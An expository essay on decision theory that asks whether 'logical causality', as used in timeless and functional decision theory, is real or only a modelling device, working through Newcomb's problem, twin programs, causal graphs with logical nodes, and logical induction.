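# Whether Logical Causality Is Real or Only a Modelling Device

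## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Logical causality is a relation that some decision theorists posit between a computation and the things in the world that depend on its result. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Of its two standard theories, one evaluates a choice by what it physically causes and the other by what it indicates. A newer family of theories adds that your choice can settle what a distant copy of you does, or what somebody has already predicted about you, because these depend on the same computation as your choice. Theorists disagree about whether "settle" describes a real relation or only a useful way for an agent to organize its uncertainty and choose which hypotheticals to consider. Comparing logical causality with physical causation is of limited help, because philosophers also disagree about what physical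 causation is.

### Two copies of one program

In one example, two copies of a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, run on separate, unconnected machines. Both receive the same input, and each must output "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are those that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives to a pair of psychological twins. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

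This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays $1,000 more, but two defectors end up far poorer than two cooperators. When the players are strangers, as in the ordinary version, the argument for defecting is strong. When they are two copies of one program, the argument has a flaw, because the two outcomes in which the players choose differently cannot happen. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the same algorithm must give the same output on the same problem, so if one player reasons its way to cooperation, the other does too.

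In what sense does one program's choice settle the other's? No signal passes between them. The person who copied the file is an ordinary common cause of both machines' behaviour, but copying it only ensured that the two outputs would agree. The choice of "cooperate" follows from the code itself, which that person may never have read. The relation also seems to hold equally well in both directions, which is odd for a cause.

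### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The best-known case of this kind predates the talk of programs. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor, now gone, has already guessed what she will do and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed she would take that box alone.

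| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose physical effects are best in expectation. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box. If the chance that it is full is *p*, then taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 in expectation. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*, so under CDT she should take both.

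Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Learning that she took one box would make it 99% likely that the box held $1,000,000, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. Learning that she took both would make it 99% likely that the $1,000,000 was missing, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

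The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished in 1978 between an act's value as news and its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants. Defenders of causal decision theory grant that one-boxers get richer but reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. They also point out that an act can be a sign of an outcome without causing it. For example, a medical condition can produce both an illness and a harmless habit, and giving up the habit then does nothing for the illness.

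As David Lewis argued in 1979, the twin case has the same structure, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. With the payoffs above, the four sums of money are also the same. Under CDT each twin should defect, and under EDT each should cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, in her head, on paper or in a computer, and bases her prediction on it. If the representation is perfect and the agent is deterministic, the representation is in effect a twin of the agent. If it is imperfect, the prediction and the act are still connected, but more weakly. On this account, Newcomb's problem is also a case of one computation carried out in two places.

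Timeless decision theory (TDT) and its later version, functional decision theory (FDT), tell the agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her computation everywhere it is carried out. Followers of either theory cooperate with their twins and take one box. They reach the same answers as EDT in these cases, but their reasoning looks much more like CDT's because they consider what would follow from the choice, not what it would be a sign of.

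### Causal graphs

All of these theories need a way to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently, and TDT uses a causal graph. The biologist Sewall Wright began causal modelling in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has since been among the most influential writers on it.

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) explains the method with a model of slippery pavements. Three of its variables are enough here: the season, whether it rains, and whether the sprinkler is on. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, which do not influence each other, so the graph has two arrows, one from the season to each.

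Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one for each variable:

season ← f₁(u₁)

rain ← f₂(season, u₂)

sprinkler ← f₃(season, u₃)

Each *u* is a background factor that stands for everything else that affects the variable but is left out of the model, such as a passing weather front in u₂ or a forgetful gardener in u₃. The model treats these factors as independent of one another. The sign ← is an instruction to compute the left side from the right, as in a computer program. An equation like *y = x + b* can be rearranged to give *x* without changing its meaning, but reversing an instruction produces a different one, and this gives the model a direction.

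The graph makes a claim about probabilities, which statisticians call the Markov condition: a variable, given its parents (the variables with arrows into it), is independent of everything that is not its descendant. Here the condition gives

p(season, rain, sprinkler) = p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season)

where the upright bar means "given". Probability theory on its own would only allow p(sprinkler | season, rain) as the last term. Leaving the rain out is a substantive claim, and weather records could refute it.

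For example, suppose a quarter of days are summer days. It rains on 20% of summer days and 60% of others, so it rains on half of all days. The sprinkler is on for 30% of summer days and 10% of others. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put the chance of rain at 40%, because the sprinkler is more likely to be on in summer. If she already knows it is summer, the chance of rain is 20% whether the sprinkler is on or off. Rain and the sprinkler are independent once the season is known, so the season "screens off" each from the other. The term is Hans Reichenbach's. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds that Reichenbach wavered between requiring independence at every value of the third variable and requiring it only at particular values. The first, stricter requirement is now more common, and the sprinkler model satisfies it.

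Now suppose that she turns the sprinkler on herself. She should not conclude that rain has become less likely. Pearl's rule for this case, called surgery or the do-operator, is to delete the arrows into the variable, replace its equation with the chosen value (sprinkler ← on), leave the other equations alone and compute what follows. The chance of rain stays at 50%, so the same graph gives a different answer when she turns the sprinkler on than when she only sees that it is on.

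Yudkowsky uses this to put the two standard theories side by side. Both weigh the utility of each outcome *x* by a probability and add up the results, and they differ only in which probability they use for an act *a*:

EDT: sum of u(x) × p(x | a)

CDT: sum of u(x) × p(x | do(a))

In Newcomb's problem, surgery on the agent's act cuts the link between the act and whatever the predictor examined, so the probability that the box is full does not change. Philosophers had earlier stated CDT without graphs, using conditionals ("if she took one box, the box would be full") or hypotheses about what depends causally on what. Those versions give the same advice in Newcomb's problem.

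### Uncertainty about what a program will output

The unknowns in the sprinkler model are all physical, but the twin programs introduce a different kind. Someone could know the full code, the input and the exact state of both machines, and still not know what they will output because she has not worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, a person who has not yet added 6,288 and 1,048 may be unsure whether the sum is above 7,300, but she can find out without any more evidence about the world.

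Yudkowsky proposes representing an unknown of this kind in the causal graph as a logical node, a variable that stands for the unknown output of a known computation. In the twin case, the node would stand for the program's output and have an arrow to each machine, making it a common cause like the season in the sprinkler graph. His main argument for logical nodes concerns two calculators on different planets.

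Hardly anyone would deny that logical dependence exists, but the claim that logical causality is real is bolder. Logical dependence is the relation between two facts that both follow from one computation or mathematical fact, and the term implies nothing about direction. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "subjunctive dependence" and contrast it with coincidence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the Paris one had been green, the Tokyo one would still have been pink. But their answers to the same sum are linked, because both follow from the same arithmetic.

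Logical causality is the bolder claim that this dependence has a direction and behaves like causation, with one logical fact upstream of others. Writers easily slip from the modest claim to the bolder one. *Newcomb's Problem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, says that the logical fact about what your algorithm outputs would "affect" both the prediction and your decision. "Affect" is a causal verb, but the idea that two facts follow from one computation does not by itself imply causation.

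### The exchange of August 2009

The question came up almost as soon as timeless decision theory did. In August 2009 Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong, after another contributor, Wei Dai, asked why he had not said earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty. In the post, Yudkowsky says an agent should choose as though controlling the output of the abstract computation it implements. A commenter brought up an example from Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, in which you raise your hand now because you want the universe of a billion years ago to have been such that you would. The reply was that the theory covers this case too, and the discussion turned to "logical control" over the value of a fixed mathematical function.

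In *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, Drescher objected to the verb "control" because it sounds too much like "cause". He preferred to say that we "choose" such an output, or have a choice about it. He presented this as a point of terminology only, but he also held that people habitually confuse having a choice about something with causally influencing it. He treated the case where the means causes the end as a special case, though the usual one.

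Yudkowsky argued that if you are uncertain about your own decision computation and draw a causal graph using Pearl's method, your decision appears as the logical cause of the million dollars in the box. He asked Drescher what made a causal link special. He first asked whether Drescher meant that the link is physical, and objected, "But what is physics except math?" He then asked whether Drescher was assuming that causal relations in physics are basic, while logical causality is only a convenient way to factor uncertainty and "a winning way to construe counterfactuals". He added that the second view "may have some justice to it".

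It is unclear how much he conceded, because the bracket may cover the whole view, including the claim that physical causes are the real ones, or only the half about logical causality. Drescher did not press him, and answered that he did not know about "ontologically basic", but that physical laws have the important property of specifying all of space-time compactly.

The phrase about factoring and construing describes two separate tasks. The first is to organise an agent's uncertainty, so that learning one program's output tells her about another's. The second is to specify what varies and what stays fixed when she imagines choosing differently. A notion of logical causality could be useful for the first task without having any special authority for the second. The sprinkler graph can be used for both, but an experimenter can turn the sprinkler on, whereas nobody can make a fixed program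 return a different output.

Advocates of these theories have not kept to one view on whether logical causality is real. The 2009 post describes counterfactuals as constructs that nobody observes and that a theorist may construe in whatever way yields a winning theory. This fits instrumentalism about logical causality, the view that it is a feature of useful models. A year later Yudkowsky claimed that his extended graphs are "more true" than the standard ones because they represent physical reality better. That claim leans towards realism, the view that the relation exists whatever anyone knows or wants. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations, and a page later they call causal dependence a special case of subjunctive dependence.

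Four answers are worth taking seriously:

- Physical causation is basic, and logical causality is a device that borrows its form.
- Both are devices, and the arrows in a physicist's graph belong to the model as much as the arrows out of a logical node do.
- Physical causation is itself a special case of mathematical dependence, so that the logical kind is the more general of the two.
- Logical dependence is real and can matter to a choice, but it is not causation.

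The idea that both are devices is less eccentric than it may sound, because philosophers who work on ordinary causal models have not settled what those models imply about the world. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* examines what makes such a model apt for analysing causation, and quotes J. Dmitri Gallow's 2016 complaint that relatively little work had made clear what endorsing a causal model commits a person to.

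None of the four answers is tied to a single decision theory. A defender of CDT can accept that logical dependence is real and still tell the twin to defect, because they think only effects should count. Someone who follows FDT can cooperate even if they regard the logical node as a fiction, because agents who use the fiction get the million.

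## Why uncertainty about a computation seems to need a node of its own

The main argument for logical nodes in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper is about organizing uncertainty and doesn't involve anyone making a choice. It starts with a purely physical case that shows what goes wrong when a causal graph leaves out something two variables share.

Yudkowsky rolls a die, writes the result on paper, and sends one sealed copy to Mongolia and another to Neptune. A helper at each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two sums are not independent. A sum of 10 in Mongolia means that the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune has to be at least 5. If you drew a graph with an arrow from each local die to its local sum and nothing joining the two places, the sums would be independent on that graph.

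The graph breaks the Markov condition. The method requires the two sums' background factors to be independent, but both factors include the number in the envelope. Giving the envelope its own variable, with an arrow to each sum, fixes this. Once you know the number in the envelope, learning the sum on Neptune doesn't help you guess the one in Mongolia. Yudkowsky follows Pearl in treating an unexplained correlation as a sign that a causal explanation is incomplete, just as we would look for a reason if two coins in distant places matched on a thousand flips in a row.

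### The two calculators

Now suppose each place has a calculator. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. Before then, you visit both, examine them transistor by transistor, and conclude that they work. You don't do the multiplication yourself, but someone trustworthy tells you the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

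For each display, you give 669186 a probability of 0.5. You also give 0.5, not 0.25, to the possibility that both will show 669186, because you expect them to agree. A graph with only physical variables has trouble with this. Writing M for Mongolia and N for Neptune, its equations are:

factory ← f₁(u₁)

calculator M ← f₂(factory)

calculator N ← f₃(factory)

display M ← f₄(calculator M, u₄)

display N ← f₅(calculator N, u₅)

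The factors u₄ and u₅ are there to hold your uncertainty. Without them, each display would be a fixed function of a state you have already inspected, which would leave no room for a probability of 0.5. But the Markov condition requires u₄ and u₅ to be independent. The factory can't account for the agreement either. It explains why the calculators are alike, but you have inspected both, and their states screen off whatever the factory could tell you. So the graph implies

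p(display M, display N | both calculators) = p(display M | both calculators) × p(display N | both calculators)

and the chance that both show 669186 comes out at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Yudkowsky adds a node for the unknown product, which he calls the "Platonic output", and draws an arrow from it to each display. The equations for the factory and the calculators stay as they were, and the rest become:

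product ← f₆(u₆)

display M ← f₇(product, calculator M)

display N ← f₈(product, calculator N)

If the product is 669186, both displays show it for certain. If it is 669168, neither does. The chance that both show 669186 is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, which is 0.5, as it should be.

If you knew the complete physical starting point of a dice roll, you couldn't learn anything more about the result from a distant event (quantum physics complicates this). But you can know the state of every transistor in two calculators and still learn about the display of the one in Mongolia from the display of the one on Neptune. You can learn about the product node only through physical processes, such as using a pocket calculator, working with pencil and paper, or doing arithmetic in your head.

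### What it costs to leave the node out

Yudkowsky uses bets to show that the difference matters. The prices and prizes below are his, and the last two columns follow from the two graphs.

| Ticket | Price | Expected value with the product node | Expected value without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $0 | $25 |
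| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | $2.10 | About $1.58 |

Someone who relied on the purely physical graph would buy the $100 ticket, which can never pay, and turn down the $2.10 ticket, which always yields a profit of ten cents.

Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to speak of its probability. Yudkowsky answers with a choice between two gambles. In one, a gunman shoots you if the product is 669186. In the other, he shoots you unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so you have a 15 in 16 chance of dying. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication would rather bet on the product. Enough choices like this would show that she treats whether the product is 669186 as roughly a coin flip, whatever she thinks of the word "probability".

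The problem also comes up in medicine, where researchers can use a pseudo-random program to decide which patients get a drug. The program is deterministic, but this is normally harmless because its output has nothing to do with the patients' health. But if an earlier trial used the same program with the same starting number on the same patients, the two trials would divide the patients in the same way, and the researchers could mistake a lasting effect of the old drug for an effect of the new one.

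### When the calculators make mistakes

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines three calculators that have a small random fault and multiply 123 by 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. He expects us to treat the displays as evidence about a single correct answer.

He gives no probabilities, but the calculation is short. Suppose that you consider only those two answers, give each 0.5 to begin with, and think that each calculator independently shows the right one 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the product is 56,088, the chance of these three displays is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it is 56,086, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. So the probability that the product is 56,088 is

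0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9

and the chance that a fourth calculator will show 56,088 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, up from 0.5. The sprinkler model works the same way, with the season in the product's place. If you knew the product for certain, the first three displays would tell you nothing about the fourth, because only independent faults would remain. In all these respects the product node behaves like an ordinary unobserved common cause.

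### What the argument proves

The last digits are enough to settle the original multiplication. Since 8 × 7 is 56, the product of 678 and 987 has to end in 6, so it is 669186. Anyone who notices this should give that value a probability of 1. The probability that both displays show 669186 is then 1 × 1, as the purely physical graph requires. The extra node is no longer needed, even though nothing has changed in Mongolia or on Neptune.

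Yudkowsky makes the same point about a logically omniscient agent, who knows everything that follows from her beliefs. The inspected states of the calculators would screen off all outside information for her. He regards probabilities over computations as a way for the rest of us to cope with not being logically omniscient.

A realist about logical causality might reply that the same argument applies to seasons. In a deterministic world, somebody who knew all the physical facts would not need probabilities about the season either, and few people would conclude that seasons are only a modelling device. But seasons vary, so weather records covering many years would show a correlation between rain and sprinklers, whoever read them. If the two calculators computed 678 × 987 many times, every display would read 669186, and things that never vary can't be correlated. If they worked through a thousand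 different multiplications, their displays would vary and match every time, but an ordinary physical fact would explain the match: somebody had entered the same numbers into both. The correlation that the product node explains therefore exists only in the beliefs of someone who hasn't done the multiplication.

The argument for a separate node resembles Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the principle for objective probabilities, not for one person's state of ignorance. Another page of the encyclopedia, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, requires the common cause to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The objective probability that 678 × 987 is 669186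 is 1, so the principle doesn't apply. The same page notes that something can meet all the statistical conditions without being a common cause. One can always invent a variable that screens off two others, such as one that records both their values.

Reichenbach's principle also needs an exception for logical connections. Hofer-Szabó, in *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, applies it only where we can rule out a direct causal "(or logical)" connection between the events. In the encyclopedia's example, typing "Lew" doesn't cause typing "Lewis" because it is part of it, although nobody could type "Lewis" without typing "Lew". Whether the calculators fall under the exception is debatable. Their displays are separate objects on separate planets, and neither reading entails the other by itself, but each does given everything you learned from your inspection.

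Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about computations shows "causelike behavior", meaning that it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about causes. This is less than a realist would want. He says he is "not making a philosophical claim about computations having Platonic existence", and he warns against reading the graph as though a calculation acted on the world. He adds that anyone who wants objective reality should look at the diagrams of particle physics, not at decision diagrams.

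He also points out that fundamental physics doesn't include calculators, but a graph with a node for one can still predict well. A realist could use this in her own defence, since calculators are real even though they aren't fundamental physical objects. But a calculator has a location, and people can break it or move it. The argument from correlated displays gives no reason to think that the product has anything comparable.

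### Agreement without an arrow

A model can also represent the displays' agreement without an upstream cause. It gives a weight of 1 to each combination in which the displays match and 0 to each in which they don't, then divides by the total. The two matching combinations get a probability of 0.5 each and the mismatches get 0. These are the same probabilities as in Yudkowsky's graph, so both models support the same bets. Statisticians use undirected models of this kind for neighbouring pixels in a photograph, without assuming that one pixel causes the next.

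The undirected model is less convenient when the calculators make mistakes. With the error rates above, a fixed penalty for each mismatched pair still reproduces every probability for three displays, but not for four. The penalty that gives three-to-one splits the right odds against unanimity gives an even split a probability of about 10%, while the model with a product node gives it about 5%. No other penalty reproduces every probability, so you would need a further rule covering all four displays at once, and more rules for each calculator you added. It is much simpler to have one variable for the correct answer and link every display to it.

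The calculators' behaviour is a good reason to include a node for the product, but it doesn't show that the product causes what they display. We can replace the arrow from the product to each display with an undirected link that has a weight of 0.9 for a match and 0.1 for a mismatch, and every probability stays the same.

The two versions differ when somebody interferes with a display. If a prankster sticks the number 669168 over the screen on Neptune, you shouldn't change your mind about the display in Mongolia. Pearl's surgery gives this result by deleting the arrows into the Neptune display, whereas an undirected link doesn't specify what to cut. But this only shows that arrows are useful for things people can interfere with, such as displays, and nobody can interfere with the product of 678 and 987.

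### Where the probabilities come from

Yudkowsky doesn't specify how an agent should assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations. For the moment, he writes, "ask a human mathematician" will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why standard probability theory doesn't help. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies every mathematical truth. So you would have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if you had never worked it out. By the same rule, a probability of 0.5 for our product is a mistake.

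Their alternative, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on a given day means the reasoner gives the sentence a 50% probability that day. A slow theorem-prover keeps adding to the list of proved results, while traders buy and sell using strategies that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting as possible every outcome consistent with the theorems proved so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

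For example, if "the product is 669186" and "the product is 669168" each cost 40 cents, a trader who knows that one of them is true, but not which, can buy both for 80 cents and collect a dollar. If the market kept making such mistakes, she could keep profiting, so a logical inductor has to learn to avoid them. The main theorem in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem-proving process.

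Garrabrant and colleagues' "Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors learn many patterns long before the theorem-prover reaches the individual cases. For instance, if no fast method can predict the later digits of π, the probability a logical inductor gives to a particular one being 7 settles at about 10%. But the guarantees concern long sequences of sentences and hold only in the limit, so they don't determine what probability to give a particular answer to 678 × 987 at a given time. The paper also describes its algorithm as far too slow for practical use.

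Logical induction neither uses nor produces causal arrows. The algorithm receives only a list of facts from the theorem-prover, such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", with no indication that any sentence is upstream of another. To cover the displays as well as the arithmetic, the market would need shares in physical facts. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, though they leave the details to later work. The prices for both displays would then depend on the price of one arithmetical sentence. That sentence would be a shared variable much like Yudkowsky's product node, but without the arrows.

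Graphs are not always a practical alternative. A Markov logic network, which has a variable for every concrete instance of each logical formula, would need a node for every intermediate state of a program on every input. Garrabrant and colleagues note that working with such a network would be barely easier than running the program. Yudkowsky avoids this by using a single node for the program's output, but he then has to get its probability from somewhere else.

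Work on the problem continues. In *Market Logic I*, posted in November 2025, Abram Demski calls Garrabrant's method a "somewhat plausible sketch" of reasoning under computational uncertainty. He points out that its prices come to resemble ordinary probabilities only because its designers assumed classical logic when they let traders bet on every "and", "or" and "not" combination of sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) is about the limits of computable inductive logics. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses statements about an AI system's own probabilities. These statements are definitely true or false, but the system may not have time to settle them. The paper attributes the resulting intermediate probabilities to limited computing resources, which is close to what Yudkowsky says about omniscience.

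None of this lets an agent work out what would be true if a computation had a different output. Once the theorem-prover has refuted "678 × 987 = 669168", the probability of that sentence goes to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues can't guarantee that the market's conditional probabilities given the sentence will be reasonable. They list the problem as open and note that it matters for decision-making, since a deterministic agent who compares three actions has to consider at least two outputs that her own program will never produce.

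## How a choice is evaluated by setting a logical node

Timeless decision theory gives the logical node a second job. The node holds an agent's uncertainty about what her program will output, and it is also what she imagines changing when she compares her options. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the rule as a formula. Slightly rewritten, it tells her to take the action A that maximizes

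sum over outcomes O of U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

U(O) is the value she puts on outcome O. The symbol □→ stands for "if this were so, that would follow", and Yudkowsky evaluates such conditionals using Pearl's surgery on a causal graph.

The agent first has to identify the right node. "This computation" is the one evaluating the formula, so the formula refers to itself. She can identify the node without already knowing the answer, because she needs only a name for the output, not its value. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1938 theorem by Stephen Kleene, which shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

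Next she conditions on the computation's starting state, meaning the beliefs, desires and methods she brings to the decision. Her decision should then give her no further evidence about its own causes. Suppose a gene causes both a desire to smoke and a higher risk of cancer. Once she notices that she wants to smoke, she already has evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking adds no more.

Then she performs the surgery by setting the output node to A. Everything downstream changes to match, including her own act and any prediction that depends on the same computation, but she draws no conclusions about anything upstream. Yudkowsky explains why in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), using an example in which each numbered action is worth its own number. An agent sees that action 7 is worth 7, then considers action 6. She thinks, "I always choose the best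 option, so if I choose 6, it must be worth at least 7." Her logic is sound, but action 6 is worth 6. Surgery blocks the inference because she no longer treats her choice as evidence about what led to it.

Finally she works out the expected value of each action and compares them.

### Newcomb's problem with the node set

In Newcomb's problem, the output node has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1% likely. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

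If she sets the physical act instead, this doesn't affect the prediction. The chance that the box is full stays at some fixed *p*, so the expected payoff is exactly $1,000 higher for taking both boxes than for taking one, as it is under CDT.

The first two figures match those of evidential decision theory. That theory conditions on the act, which changes the probability of everything correlated with it, including the gene in the smoking case. TDT instead sets the output node, which changes only what lies downstream of it. A follower of TDT therefore takes one box, and smokes if she likes cigarettes.

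Yudkowsky complains that causal decision theory (CDT) gets its answer from a false prediction. If half of all previous players found a full box, a causal agent might set *p* at 0.5 and value taking both boxes at $501,000, although people who take both average $11,000. An agent who knows that she follows CDT can avoid this mistake. She expects to take both boxes, so she can set *p* at 0.01. She then correctly values taking both boxes at $11,000, and values taking one at $10,000.

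A causal agent and a follower of TDT would both value taking two boxes at $11,000. They disagree only about what the causal agent would have got by taking one box, which she isn't going to do. She values that option at $10,000, and the follower of TDT values it at $990,000.

### Several places to cut

Functional decision theory keeps the surgery and widens the graph. For an agent with probabilities P, a graph G and observations x, Yudkowsky and Soares compare expected values as follows:

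CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expectation. In the second line, the agent sets the output of the FDT function, given her model and what she has seen. Her observations determine which node she sets, whereas a causal agent would add them to her evidence. The graph can contain any sort of dependence on that output, whether physical, logical or mathematical. Yudkowsky and Soares care less about the graph than about its result, which should be that when the agent imagines acting differently, she changes everything that depends on her function's output and nothing else.

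FDT's proponents concede that it rests on weaker foundations than CDT does. Pearl explained how to learn causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to learn the logical ones, so FDT has to take the graph as given.

Pearl's method doesn't settle which node to set, either. Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009) describes three candidates: the act, the agent's "innards" (the physical circuitry between her senses and her behaviour), and the output of the algorithm she runs. Here is what each recommends in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against a distant agent who runs the same algorithm but has no physical connection to her.

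| Node the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Distant agent with the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical act | Take both boxes | Defect |
| Physical innards | Take one box | Defect |
| Algorithm's output | Take one box | Cooperate |

The second row weakens Newcomb's problem as evidence for logical causality. If the predictor scanned the agent's brain, her brain physically caused both the prediction and the act. Setting her innards to the one-boxing kind makes the box probably full through ordinary causation, so she doesn't need a logical node to get the million. The second and third rows give different results only for the distant agent.

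In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related suggestion, that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this situation. Such agents are possible, so she wouldn't have to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it lacks, and the problem of what follows from an impossible supposition wouldn't arise. His suggestion works well for a predictor who has studied her. It is less clear that if she were a different kind of agent, a stranger on another planet would be too.

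### Trying the other act just once

In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A causal agent who takes both boxes and gets $1,000 believes that the opaque box would still have been empty if she had taken only that box, but she never finds out because she always takes both.

Suppose she does so just once, out of curiosity. A good predictor foresees her curiosity, so she probably finds the million, and her old belief looks mistaken. Someone who refuses cigarettes for fear of the gene could also smoke once out of curiosity. Because the gene didn't cause that choice, her risk of cancer is no higher than before, and the evidential reasoning that kept her from smoking looks mistaken too. According to Yudkowsky, only timeless counterfactuals pass this kind of test.

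The causal theorist can reasonably reply that her claim was about an occasion on which the predictor had foreseen two-boxing and left the box empty. She never claimed that the box would be empty for people who experiment. On the day of the experiment the box was full, and by her reckoning she could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. The two halves of Yudkowsky's argument are also in tension, because if nobody can test a counterfactual about an act not taken, then taking the act doesn't test it either.

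She could also propose a better experiment. Scientists testing a drug assign it at random rather than letting patients choose it, so that nothing that would influence the patients' choices can distort the result. Suppose the agent decides how many boxes to take by flipping a coin, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. Over many rounds, the opaque box will be full equally often whichever way the coin lands, and taking both boxes will pay $1,000 more on average, just as CDT predicts.

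A defender of TDT would object that the coin destroys the connection in dispute, because the computation that the predictor modelled no longer produces the act. The objection is fair, but it means the two sides disagree about what counts as trying the other act. Trying it out of curiosity keeps the arrow from the algorithm to the act, which the coin removes, so each experiment supports the theory that cuts the graph in the same place.

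Yudkowsky concludes that, since observation can't settle the matter, an agent should adopt whichever rule for counterfactuals brings her the best results. This makes counterfactuals modelling devices, because the rule is chosen for its results, even if it also describes a real relation. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly treat an agent's hypotheticals as devices, calling them "decision-theoretic instruments" and comparing them to notes on scratch paper.

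They also say that FDT does well because its hypotheticals track dependence relations that the agent believes exist. This gives a realist some support, since the hypotheticals may work because they fit the world. However, the fact they have to fit is that predictions match acts, and a causal agent believes that too. In their version of an old story, Death can perfectly predict whether a woman will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting for her. They grant that a causal agent in her position knows she can't escape. She and an FDT agent agree about where Death will be, and differ only in the hypotheticals they consult.

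### Who decides what counts as winning

The claim that an agent would do better with timeless counterfactuals is itself counterfactual, because it compares what she gets with what she would have got. Chris Leong has made a more general version of this objection, that we seem to need counterfactuals already to explain or justify any account of them.

Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty in 2009, when Gary Drescher proposed that an agent should choose how to reason about her options by asking which way of reasoning would turn out best. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he answered that the result depends on the theory she starts with. A causal agent who considers rewriting herself at seven in the morning will see a benefit in one-boxing if the predictor examines her after seven, since her new code will physically affect the prediction. She will see no benefit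 if the predictor examined her at six. She ends up with a theory that takes one box or two depending on the time of the scan, and by her own standards she can't improve it.

Defenders of FDT can't avoid counterfactuals by comparing average payoffs alone. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case in which only people with a dangerous lesion smoke, smoking is worth $1,000 to them, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. The averages are again $990,000 for those who refrain and $11,000 for those who smoke, yet FDT recommends smoking.

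They reply that the statistics come from people who don't all decide by the same theory. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. On this view, we should compare how whole groups do when each follows one theory from the start. CDT's own advice partly supports this comparison, since a causal agent who was offered the chance early enough would bind herself to take one box but wouldn't bind herself not to smoke.

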